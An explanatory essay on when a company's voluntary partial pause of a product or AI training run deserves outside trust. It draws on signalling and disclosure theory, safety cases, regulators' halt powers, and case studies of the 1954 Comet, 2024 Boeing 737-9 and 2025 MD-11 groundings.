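# What makes a voluntary partial deployment pause credible to outside observers

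## What a voluntary partial pause is and why outsiders doubt it

A voluntary partial pause is a company's decision, made without a legal order, to stop some of its activity with a product and continue the rest. The pause may cover certain places, users or functions. An artificial intelligence (AI) developer may instead pause a training run, the long computation that builds or adjusts a model. Several AI pauses in 2026 interrupted training, testing or staff use rather than a product on sale. Airlines, drug makers and robotaxi operators have also stopped part of their business before anyone ordered them to, and each time people outside the company had to judge whether it was repairing a fault or protecting its reputation.

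A pause differs from a recall, in which a company takes back or repairs products that customers already hold, and from a withdrawal, which takes a product off the market with no stated plan to bring it back. It also differs from a halt ordered by an authority with legal power. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an emergency airworthiness directive, an immediately binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying an aircraft type. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a clinical hold, which stops or limits a drug trial.

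A pause counts as voluntary if no order binds the company when it begins, even if the company expects one later that day. Calling a pause voluntary therefore describes the company's legal position at the start and implies nothing about its motive. A voluntary pause can become compulsory if a regulator later orders it, or permanent if the company never finds the cause of its problem and withdraws the product.

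### Two companies, one announcement

A company that has found a dangerous fault and put its engineers to work on it can announce that safety comes first, that it has stopped the affected service, and that it will resume when it is confident. Another company with a similar fault can publish the same statement when it has no repair and expects the newspapers to lose interest within a month. Outsiders can read the statement but can't see what either company is doing about the fault.

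Announcing a pause is weak evidence that a company is really making repairs. In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 are really repairing, so an observer starts with a 50% belief that any given company is. All 100 repairing companies announce a pause, and so do 90 of the others. Of the 190 companies that announce, 100 are repairing, so seeing an announcement raises the observer's belief only to about 53%.

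Now suppose some firms also publish checkable exit criteria, meaning conditions for resuming the paused activity, stated so that an outsider can tell whether the company has met them. If 80 of the repairing firms and 20 of the others do this, an observer's belief that a firm with published criteria is repairing rises from 50% to 80%.

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the updated odds that a firm is repairing equal the starting odds multiplied by a ratio: the rate at which repairing firms produce the evidence, divided by the rate at which other firms produce it. That ratio is 1 to 0.9, or about 1.1, for the bare announcement and 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, for the exit criteria. If a company publishes no criteria, belief that it is repairing drops to 20%, because that group contains only 20 repairing firms and 80 others.

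If 70 firms with nothing to show learn that exit criteria win trust and start publishing some, belief in a firm with criteria falls back to 53%. These percentages are invented, but researchers have used recalls and self-reporting to test statistically whether voluntary action predicts improvement in real industries.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations raised the same doubt more bluntly in a public letter to the US Senate, where they called for binding rules on advanced AI. They complained that neither lawmakers nor the public have "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do or whether companies keep their own commitments. Voluntary transparency, they wrote, reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The signatories were lobbying for a law, so they had good reason to stress the doubt, but their point about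 access doesn't depend on their motives.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver, whose response determines the outcome for both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into blocks and reports only which block the truth falls in. For example, a company whose engineers privately rate a fault at 73 out of 100 might tell the public only that it is "serious". Messages carry more information when the two sides' interests are closer.

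That last result gives outsiders reason both to doubt and to believe what a company says about its pause. A company that loses revenue every day of the pause has a reason to resume early that its passengers or patients do not share. But it also has its own reasons to fear a second accident, and to that extent even its unverified statements deserve some weight.

A company gives something up when it pauses deployment, but the standard theory of costly signals doesn't support concluding that a pause is sincere just because it is expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines employers who cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, so they look at education instead. It shows that education can separate good workers from poor ones only if it costs the good ones less. If it costs everyone the same, everyone facing the same wages will choose the same amount.

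His numerical example has one group of workers who produce 1 and another who produce 2. Education level *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group half that. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it raises a worker's pay by 1. That raise is worth the education to the more productive workers if *y\**/2 is less than 1, but not to the less productive workers if *y\** is more than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups.

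The same reasoning applies to a company on pause. Suppose regaining public trust is worth 100 million dollars, and passing an outside test costs 40 million if the company has fixed its fault and 150 million if it hasn't. A company that has fixed the fault gains 60 million by taking the test, while one that hasn't would lose 50 million and so finds a reason to decline. Taking the test is a costly signal, which is an act that persuades because a company that hadn't fixed the fault would find it too expensive to imitate.

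The test separates the two firms only while the value of trust lies between their two costs. If trust were worth 30 million, neither firm would take the test. If it were worth 200 million, both would, and outsiders could no longer tell the firms apart by which one took it. The public would still get what it wanted if the unrepaired firm spent its 150 million on a late repair, but the test would have failed if the firm spent the money hiding the fault from the testers.

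If a halt instead costs either firm 40 million in lost sales, both will accept it to gain the 100 million in trust, and observers will learn nothing. Exit criteria can make the halt more expensive for the firm with the unrepaired fault, because a firm that cannot meet them has to stay shut while its repaired competitor reopens. Any expense beyond what observers need to tell the two firms apart is waste. In Spence's example, where the two groups are equal in size, even the more productive workers end up worse off than if nobody had signalled.

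Spence designed his model for people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Aircraft makers and AI developers make public statements constantly, and outsiders who catch a company in a false one will trust it less later. Their announcements may therefore be more credible than his model implies, provided that the truth eventually comes out, which may take years when failures are rare.

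A company can also try to bind itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rival states about its AI, defines a credible commitment as one that the other side believes the promiser will keep. It distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which make breaking the promise difficult or impossible. A company that gave an outside body a veto over the restart would be attempting a foreclosure guarantee.

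### Why silence counts against a company

So far the company could say anything. If outsiders can verify its statements, it can still withhold facts but cannot safely lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the consequence with boxes of apples. Customers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller doesn't label the box, customers should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could truthfully have written "at least three". If the seller writes "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Every seller with something better to report gains by reporting it, so only the worst have a reason to stay silent.

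Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, such as a regulated firm facing its regulator. When communication is free and decision-makers can detect that something is missing, they assume that the missing part is very unfavourable, so the firm's best reply is to disclose everything. A company on pause that is known to have finished an investigation, but publishes none of it, invites outsiders to assume that the findings are very unfavourable.

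The conditions are demanding, though. Grossman contrasted facts that a third party can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to test. The statement "We have strengthened our safeguards" is closer to the doctor's claim. For qualities that nobody can verify directly, Grossman suggested a warranty against an event that everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. The equivalent for a pause would be a promise to stop again if a named kind of incident recurs.

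Outsiders must also know that the company has the information. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it has finished its tests, and that finished tests are equally likely to show that the product is safe or dangerous. A company with good results publishes them, while one with bad results or no results yet stays silent. Silence then raises outsiders' estimate of the chance that the product is dangerous from 50% to about 71%. A company with bad results can therefore keep outsiders uncertain by never saying whether its tests are complete.

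Real audiences are less sceptical of silence than these models assume. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which people with private information disclosed what was favourable and withheld the rest. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Pauses are infrequent and their outcomes slow to emerge, so the public gets little such feedback, and those who pause may benefit from staying silent.

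Most statements about a pause fall between verifiable disclosure and cheap talk (claims that can be false without penalty), which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats as two ends of a continuum. Laws against misleading investors or regulators move a company's statements towards the verifiable end, and so does a reputation the company values.

### Four things to look for, and how a company could fake them

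According to the theory, an observer can examine four features of a pause. One is disclosure, which is what the company reveals about the fault, how it came to light and what harm it did. A company can fake openness by describing at length an incident journalists already know about while omitting unreported near misses. It can also release so much material that the awkward finding is hard to locate. A useful test is whether the disclosure contains anything damaging that outsiders would not otherwise have learned.

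Criteria for ending a pause are harder to fake if they name a measurement and a threshold, though a company can still choose a threshold it has already passed. A criterion like "when we are confident" commits the company to nothing. A staged return, in which each wider step depends on results from the one before, gives outsiders several chances to check. But if the company doesn't state what results would stop the expansion, the stages only slow the launch.

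Companies can also rewrite their conditions. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the matching safety procedures. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes between versions of such policies, found that version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and found no notice of the change from the company. Anthropic did announce the change when it later removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. A company can edit the conditions for ending a pause as easily as these conditions for starting one, so it helps to have a dated public copy.

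AI developers had promised little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 of them on whether they had a policy of pausing development until their controls were good enough. The top four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or lower. xAI was one of the top four, yet its wording was that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

Continued activities are what the company keeps doing, selling or developing during the pause. The company chooses which part to stop, and it can choose one that earns little or was about to end anyway. It can stop a service in one city and expand it in another, or suspend one training run and move the staff and computers to another that carries the same risk. How much the company stops matters less than whether it stops the dangerous activity. For example, if a fault is in software that every vehicle runs, halting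 a tenth of the fleet protects only the people near those vehicles.

A third-party check is an examination by someone outside the company. Its value depends on the examiner's access, the scope of the questions, the examiner's freedom to publish, and who pays. A company can hire a respected examiner but ask a narrow question or supply a specially prepared version of the product. It can also keep a veto over the report and release only the parts it likes. Being paid by the company does not by itself discredit an examiner, since companies also pay their financial auditors. But if the company can also suppress the findings, outsiders have little more to rely on than the company's own claims.

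### Safety cases

Exit criteria state what must be true before a restart, but they don't explain why meeting them would make the product safe. Engineers in several industries explain this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

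Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, applied the idea to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A case has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope. In their illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to do such harm. The evidence is test reports, including some by outside specialists who attack the system to find weaknesses. The scope covers release to anyone with a free account and a limited amount of later improvement to the model. Once developers reach that limit, they must write a new case.

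The developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it. The system is presumed unsafe until the case shows otherwise. This reverses the usual position during a pause, when the public often has to show that the danger remains.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think well of it, and that critics blame it for giving false assurance. Feakins and colleagues call this failure "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They complain that AI developers concentrate on the moment of release and neglect the choices made throughout design and training. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions during development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".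 A company that drafts its safety case in the last week of a pause, with the restart date already fixed, is open to the same objection.

### Who can order a halt, and who can block a return

Legal powers affect how much a voluntary halt proves. An operator that expects an order to stop soon gives up very little by stopping first. If an authority must approve the restart, outsiders do not have to rely on the company's own exit criteria.

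For frontier AI those powers are new or missing. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious US federal bills in early December that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which in their view would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It penalises them for breaking that framework or making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a false announcement riskier, but it creates no power to order a halt.

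The European Union has gone further by allowing the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The Commission can also make a provider's voluntary commitments to reduce a systemic risk legally binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but judged the Commission's AI Office badly short of staff. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler (2026) reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The power to request restriction or withdrawal applies to models on the market. For a paused training run, the Commission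 would have to rely on its separate power to request risk-reduction measures, which requires a prior evaluation and serious, substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

| Field | Who can compel a halt | Who can block a return |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | The FAA, by emergency airworthiness directive | The FAA, until operators complete the work it requires |
| US medicines | The FDA, by clinical hold on a trial or by suspending a biological product's licence; the health secretary, by suspending a drug's approval over an imminent hazard | The FDA, while a hold or suspension lasts; it must also approve major label changes |
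| US robotaxis | The federal road safety agency, by ordering a recall; state agencies, by suspending permits where the state requires them | The state agency that suspended the permit |
| Frontier AI, United States | No agency under a dedicated federal statute; three bills would create the power | No agency under a dedicated statute, though the administration in practice exercises some control over releases |
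| Frontier AI, California | No agency under the 2025 law; the attorney general can seek penalties in court | No agency under the 2025 law |
| Frontier AI, European Union | The Commission, by a request backed by fines | The Commission, by maintaining a restriction or enforcing binding commitments; Article 93 sets out no separate approval to resume |

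## The Comet airliner, 1954: flights resumed before the cause was known

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service. British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state-owned long-distance airline, began that service on 2 May 1952. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to hold a pressure 8.25 pounds per square inch above the air outside, a difference about 50% greater than usual. The cabin's aluminium skin stretched during each climb and relaxed during each descent.

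On 10 January 1954 a Comet left Rome for London. Twenty minutes later, as it neared 27,000 feet, a radio message from its crew broke off mid-sentence, and the aircraft fell into the sea off Elba. All 29 passengers and six crew died.

BOAC stopped its Comet passenger flights the next day without being ordered to, but the pause was partial. According to Hansard (1954), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the government pointed out on 20 January that the Comets still had their certificates of airworthiness, the official approval an airliner needs to fly, and that BOAC was using them for training flights. Two French airlines also took their Comets out of passenger service, but the Royal Canadian Air Force, which carried no paying public, did not.

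BOAC got credit for the halt at once. In the script of the newsreel *Comets Grounded* (1954), dated 15 January, the commentator said the voluntary decision could only increase confidence in British air travel, "whatever the outcome of the inspection may be". Passengers had hardly lost confidence, since The Spectator (1954) reported that only one of the thousands who had booked cancelled between the news of the crash and the suspension. A second newsreel script, *Comets grounded for Examination* (1954), described engineers testing thousands of parts for signs of metal fatigue to discover the cause of the crash.

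### Six suspects and a list of repairs

On 11 January BOAC met the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, to which the government had delegated the technical approval of aircraft. They set up a committee under Charles Abell, BOAC's deputy operations director for engineering. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) gives the committee's purpose as deciding what modifications were necessary before BOAC could properly ask the minister to agree to flights resuming. The committee looked for possible causes in order to know what to modify, and settled on six.

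| Suspected cause | What the reviewers examined or changed |
|---|---|
| Flutter, a dangerous vibration of the control surfaces | Special inspection of the surfaces, their balance arms and the mechanism that moves them |
| Structural failure under gusts | Survey of every part that earlier experience made suspect |
| Faulty flying controls | Investigation of the hydraulic units and mechanical linkages |
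| Metal fatigue | Mainly the wing: one modification and two special inspections |
| Sudden loss of cabin pressure | Window panels, and records of accidental damage and its repair |
| Engine fire | Removal of every fire risk they could imagine, plus steel plate around the turbines in case a blade broke |

When the committee finished its work, it still thought fire was the most likely cause. It had considered metal fatigue, in which repeated loads crack a part that could easily bear any one of them. But its members were thinking of the wing, because cracks had recently appeared in the wing of a prototype being tested at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's research centre at Farnborough.

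When flights resumed, the evidence that the cabin was sound looked excellent. In 1953 de Havilland had pressurised a front section of the cabin 18,000 times before a fatigue crack at a window corner ended the test. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 pressurised flights in its working life, and the aircraft lost off Elba had made 1,290.

### Who approved the return

On 19 February BOAC's chairman sent Abell's report to Alan Lennox-Boyd, the Minister of Transport and Civil Aviation. He wrote that if no further sign of the cause emerged before the inspections and modifications were complete, BOAC considered that it would have taken every possible step. This criterion for ending the pause allowed flights to resume with the cause still unknown, although new evidence could have delayed them.

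Lennox-Boyd relied on two advisory bodies. Lord Brabazon, chairman of the Air Registration Board, conceded that nobody had established a definite cause for the accident. But he said the modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause", and his board saw no reason to keep passengers off the aircraft once BOAC had completed and flight-tested them. The Air Safety Board was more uneasy. It told the minister on 5 March that it could not rule out a shared cause between the Elba crash and the earlier loss of a Comet in a storm near Calcutta, which an Indian court had blamed on the weather. It still recommended a return to normal use, without special restrictions, because "everything humanly possible has been done".

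Both recommendations have a reasonable argument behind them. If the true cause is on the list and the engineers have dealt with every item, the aircraft is safe even though nobody knows which item mattered. But the argument depends on the list being complete, and people can look hard and produce a long list without looking in the right place. Even if the boards had been 90% sure that the list included the cause, and every repair had been perfect, there would have been a one in ten chance that the fleet would return to service with its fault uncorrected.

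The two approvals were also less independent than they looked. The Air Registration Board had representatives on Abell's committee, and aircraft operators, manufacturers and insurers held most of the Board's own seats. Brabazon sat on the Air Safety Board as well. Both bodies had good access, and there is no sign that anyone hid anything from them, but nobody repeated de Havilland's test on a complete cabin before they gave their advice.

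On 8 March, Lennox-Boyd told the Commons that BOAC, not he, had suspended the flights, but that he recognised his "very considerable responsibility" for their resumption (Hansard, 1954). He said that the modifications were nearly complete and praised the two boards. He did not mention that neither board knew why the aircraft had crashed.

Passenger flights resumed on 23 March, after a ten-week pause. The first Comet left London for Johannesburg with 36 passengers, according to the press report *Comet Flights Resume*. By then the Royal Navy's salvage ships had raised the engines, the centre section of the wing and parts of the rear fuselage, but little else. The engines had reached the manufacturer's works only two days earlier, and the wing section did not reach Farnborough until 5 April.

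Engineers who took the recovered engines apart found no failure that could have caused the crash, and the wreckage showed that fire had broken out only after the cabin burst. Some of this evidence against the cause the committee most suspected had already been recovered when passenger flights resumed. In fairness, the people who decided to resume flights did not expect to recover much more. The navy eventually raised about 70% of the aircraft by weight, far more than anyone had hoped for in March.

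### The second loss

On 8 April, sixteen days after flights resumed, a Comet that South African Airways had chartered from BOAC left Rome for Cairo. It crashed near Naples at about the end of its climb to 35,000 feet, killing all 14 passengers and seven crew. This aircraft had been through the special checks and modifications, and on 15 February its cabin had passed a proof test at 11 pounds per square inch, a third above working pressure.

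BOAC suspended its Comet flights again that night. On 12 April the government announced that Lennox-Boyd had withdrawn the type's certificate of airworthiness, which turned a voluntary halt into a compulsory one. The wreck lay at 520 fathoms, more than 3,000 feet down, and could not be salvaged, according to Hansard (1954). Any explanation would have to come from the Elba wreckage and experiments.

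### The water tank at Farnborough

The government gave the investigation to Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment and a member of the Air Safety Board. Two aircraft had now failed at a similar stage of flight, and the modifications made after Elba seemed to rule out many other explanations. On 18 April Hall decided to test a whole cabin by pressurising it repeatedly.

His engineers tested a BOAC Comet, known as Yoke Uncle, that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. They put the fuselage in a specially built tank and filled the tank and the cabin with water together, so that the weight of the water inside would not distort the structure. Each cycle simulated one flight. They pumped more water into the cabin until the pressure difference matched that of a normal flight, then released it, and they bent the wings during the cycle to imitate gusts. After roughly every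 1,000 cycles they raised the pressure to 11 pounds per square inch as a proof test. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a failing cabin would split instead of exploding. Air at that pressure would have burst the cabin with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed most of the evidence.

The tests began in early June. After 1,830 simulated flights, or 3,060 counting the aircraft's earlier real ones, the cabin split open from the corner of a window. It split during a proof test, but the investigators did not think the extra pressure was important. Algae in the water had discoloured the metal where the split began, so a crack must have been open there for several cycles before it spread. A few more flights at normal pressure would have had much the same result.

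De Havilland repaired the cabin, and the engineers attached strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, near the window corners. They estimated that the stress at the edge of the skin was more than 40,000 pounds per square inch at working pressure. A single steady pull of about 65,000 would break the alloy. De Havilland's designers had calculated an average of 28,000 over two or three inches of skin, but a fatigue crack starts where the stress is highest.

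The tank test did not by itself explain the crash off Elba. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, told the inquiry that it showed fatigue was a possible cause, but not necessarily a probable one. He was troubled that the two lost aircraft had made only 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, far fewer than the test aircraft, Yoke Uncle. The investigators replied that nominally identical structures vary a great deal in fatigue life. At such high stress, the longest-lived can be expected to last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived, and among these three aircraft the difference was just over three times.

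Scratches and paint marks on the recovered wings showed that pieces of the cabin had hit them while the wings were still whole, so the cabin had broken first. In July Farnborough had the search extended back along the flight path towards Rome, and in August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two windows for radio aerials. It showed signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near a window corner, where the break probably began. With the other suspected causes eliminated, the court attributed the Elba accident without hesitation to fatigue of the pressure cabin. For the Naples accident, where almost nothing could be salvaged, it said only that the same cause was at least possible.

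One remaining question was why the cabin section in de Havilland's own fatigue test had lasted 18,000 cycles. Before that test, the company had twice pumped the section up to double the working pressure to prove its strength. This stretched the metal at the window corners slightly and permanently, which lowered the stress there in later cycles and made the section last longer than a new cabin would. The court called this at least a partial explanation. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a later review of the accidents, treats it as the decisive mistake. No Comet in service had been through the same treatment, so the test that had reassured everyone did not represent their cabins.

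### A sincere pause with the wrong condition

The public inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cohen, reported on 1 February 1955. It found that nobody deserved blame for letting the Comets fly again, which both boards had recommended. At the time there had been only one unexplained Comet accident, and Britain and other countries did not normally ground a whole type because of one. The experts had also dealt with every feature they then considered dangerous. The court found that the minister had been properly advised in March 1954.

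That is a fair verdict on the people involved, given what they knew, but their criterion for resuming flights was still not a good one. An outsider could have inspected the aircraft and confirmed that BOAC had made the modifications it promised, but completing them gave no evidence that any of them addressed the fault.

Asking whether BOAC was sincere would not have helped either. The airline gave up its Comet passenger services for ten weeks, let the regulator take part in the review and had every reason to fear a second crash. Costly signals can't distinguish a company that is honestly mistaken from one that has found the fault, because both will accept the same losses. Airlines could end the later groundings of the 737-9 in 2024 and the MD-11 in 2025 with an inspection approved by the regulator because investigators knew which part had failed.

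One reply is that BOAC could not have waited for certainty. The decisive piece of wreckage was recovered seven months after the crash and might never have been found. If the first Comet had fallen where the second did, investigators would have had almost nothing to examine. Even with the tank test and the wreckage, Tye remained unsatisfied. A rule that no aircraft may fly until every expert agrees on the cause of the last accident could ground a safe type of aircraft forever.

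This is a good argument against demanding certainty, but BOAC had other options. The tank test needed no wreckage from the sea, and only eleven weeks passed between Hall's decision to run it and the redirected search that followed the cabin's failure. The first pause lasted about as long. This criticism is partly hindsight, since it took the second accident to turn Hall's attention to the cabin and put the government's full resources behind the work. But the boards could have made the return to service depend on testing the main assumption used to clear the cabin, as well as on finishing the repairs.

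Returning the Comet to service gradually would have been a poor substitute for finding the cause. Fatigue damage builds up with each flight, so a few weeks without an accident on the Johannesburg route would have revealed little about the safety of the hundreds of flights to come.

Resuming flights early didn't save the aircraft commercially. After the Naples crash, The Spectator (1954) argued that no type could succeed if it kept having accidents, however rare, "for which no rational explanation can be found". In February 1955 the government accepted all the court's recommendations and said that the original Comet could not return to airline use without extensive and costly modifications, according to Hansard (1955). The redesigned Comet 4 began commercial flights four years after the grounding. By then British rules required a repeated-pressure test on a complete cabin that had not already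 been used for strength tests.

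## The 737-9 in 2024 and the MD-11 in 2025: airlines ground jets before the regulator does

On the evening of 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an exit opening the airline doesn't use, blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew returned to Portland and landed safely with all 171 passengers, some of whom needed medical treatment. Boeing had delivered the aircraft two months earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, later found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing.

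BOAC had grounded its Comets without knowing what had broken, but the cause of the 737-9 accident was known the same night. At 11:42 pm Pacific time, Alaska's chief executive, Ben Minicucci, announced that the airline was grounding all 65 of its 737-9s, though no regulator had ordered it to, according to the dated log on its website (Alaska Airlines, 2024). Each aircraft would return "only after completion of full maintenance and safety inspections", which Minicucci expected to take a few days. United Airlines, the largest operator of the type, at first took only some of its jets out of service for inspection (Fortune, 2024).

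### Eighteen aircraft return for a few hours

At nine the next morning, Alaska said it had inspected more than a quarter of the fleet and found nothing worrying. It was probably this fast because mechanics had already inspected the door plugs on 18 of the 65 aircraft during recent heavy maintenance, a periodic overhaul in which they open up much of the structure. Alaska reported those earlier checks at noon, counted them as meeting its condition, and put the 18 aircraft back into service that day.

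Then the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It barred any 737-9 with a door plug from flying until its operator had inspected it and corrected any faults, using a method that a named FAA office had approved (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2024). Alaska withdrew the 18 aircraft again while it asked the FAA whether they needed more work. The FAA eventually required a new inspection of every grounded aircraft, including those 18.

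Anyone who read Minicucci's statement at midnight would probably have expected new inspections, because it didn't say that checks made before the accident could count. There is no evidence that the 18 aircraft were unsafe, and mechanics had examined the same part on them that failed in the accident. But Alaska had set its own condition for returning aircraft to service and declared it met for those 18 in about twelve hours, before anyone had established why the plug came off. Two days later, its technicians reported loose hardware on some aircraft while preparing the fleet for the official inspections. Alaska published this finding but didn't say whether it involved any of the 18.

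### Three weeks to agree an inspection

The FAA's directive specified who had to approve the inspection method but not what the method was. Boeing wrote the first version of the instructions, and the FAA approved a way to comply on 8 January. The next day the agency announced that Boeing was revising the instructions after feedback. On 12 January the FAA (2024) said it would not approve the revised version until it had data from trial inspections of 40 aircraft. Alaska inspected 20 of them.

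A board of safety experts convened by the FAA then examined the method, and the agency approved it on 24 January. The main steps were to inspect specific bolts, guide tracks and fittings, examine both door plugs and dozens of associated parts, retighten the fasteners, and correct any damage (FAA, 2024). The work took up to 12 hours per aircraft, compared with the four to eight that the FAA had estimated on 6 January. Alaska resumed 737-9 flights on 26 January, three weeks after the accident, and added aircraft as mechanics finished work on them.

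The 40 trial inspections let the FAA learn from the grounded fleet before setting the conditions for returning it to service. Alaska's original plan had no such step.

Milgrom's argument that silence means bad news assumes that a company is free to disclose what it knows. During an official accident investigation it often isn't, so outsiders should infer less from what it leaves out. Alaska, for example, wrote in its log on 8 January that it needed the NTSB's permission to release information about the damaged aircraft and its earlier maintenance.

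### The separate cap on Boeing's production

The inspections returned each aircraft to its approved design but couldn't show how a new jet had left the factory with a plug that would come off. The FAA addressed that separately on 24 January, when it told Boeing that it would allow no increase in production of the 737 MAX, the family that includes the 737-9, and no new production lines "until we are satisfied" that Boeing had resolved its quality-control problems.

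A six-week audit then found failures in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing and handled and stored parts. According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the agency withheld further details because its investigation was continuing. Boeing submitted a corrective plan in May 2024, and senior FAA officials met the company weekly to review its progress. In October 2025 the agency raised Boeing's production cap from 38 aircraft a month to 42.

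Airlines could therefore fly their jets again after three weeks, while Boeing waited 21 months for permission to build faster. The two restrictions had different purposes, and an airline's willingness to ground its jets was not evidence that Boeing had fixed the problems in its factory. The FAA's standard, "until we are satisfied", is as hard for an outsider to test as a company's "when we are confident", but the FAA doesn't lose sales while it waits.

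### Louisville, and three days before anyone stopped

On 4 November 2025, the left engine and its pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing, tore off a UPS cargo plane during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The plane was an MD-11, a three-engined jet designed by McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing bought in 1997. It crashed into buildings just beyond the runway. All three crew members died, as did 12 people on the ground, one of them 51 days later.

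UPS and FedEx did not ground their MD-11s until the night of 7 November. Earlier that day, Boeing had recommended that the type's three operators suspend flights while it did more engineering analysis, Air Cargo News reported. UPS said it had made the decision "proactively", although it was following Boeing's recommendation. The FAA issued its emergency directive the next day, which FreightWaves' *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection* described as formalising what the two airlines had already done.

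On 14 November the FAA extended the order to the MD-10 and DC-10, older relatives of the MD-11. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) gives the similar structure of their engine pylons as the reason. Boeing's recommendation had gone only to MD-11 operators. Few of the older aircraft were still flying, but ch-aviation counted seven active DC-10s in the United States, flown by 10 Tanker Air Carrier, Omega Air and Orbis. The voluntary groundings covered only two companies' fleets, whereas the regulator could ground the suspect design at every operator that used it.

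### A failure that Boeing had judged harmless

At the time of both orders, investigators did not know why the engine had come off. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* of January 2026 traced the separation to the joint between the pylon and the wing. This joint contains a spherical bearing, a metal ball inside a ring. Fatigue cracks had started all the way around the ring, at the edge of a groove on its inner surface, and had spread through about 75% of the fracture area before the rest broke under load. The lugs that held the bearing had also broken.

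In 2011 Boeing had already told operators about four broken bearing rings on three aircraft, and advised that the failure would not endanger a flight. It recommended replacing worn bearings with a redesigned one that lacked the groove, but operators could still fit the old design.

Later documents and hearings showed that others had accepted that judgement. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, reported that UPS had never made its mechanics do the more detailed bearing inspection that Boeing had recommended. UPS answered that Boeing had said the problem did not threaten flight safety and the existing inspections were sufficient. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to extend the interval between required inspections from 19,900 flights to 29,260, even though Boeing had by then received seven reports of flawed bearings. The aircraft that crashed had made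 21,043 flights, so it would already have been due for a thorough inspection under the original schedule.

At hearings in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had misunderstood the danger. Boeing wrote the procedure for returning the MD-11 to service and the FAA approved it, but both had misjudged the same part for years, so the FAA's approval may not settle whether the jet is safe to fly.

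The NTSB made the most useful third-party check, although it had no power to decide when the aircraft could fly again. It had the wreckage and its own laboratory, and it published findings that embarrassed the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator.

### One airline repairs its fleet and another retires it

FedEx and Boeing developed a new part to correct the flaw. In May 2026 the FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning the aircraft to service, and on 10 May FedEx flew its first commercial MD-11 flights in six months, from Memphis to Los Angeles and Miami. Kulisch reported in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that airlines had to replace the bearing before an aircraft could fly. FedEx planned to remove pylons wherever its aircraft were parked around the world and ship them to Memphis and Indianapolis for the work. Operators must now also replace the bearings every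 4,000 flights, according to Funk.

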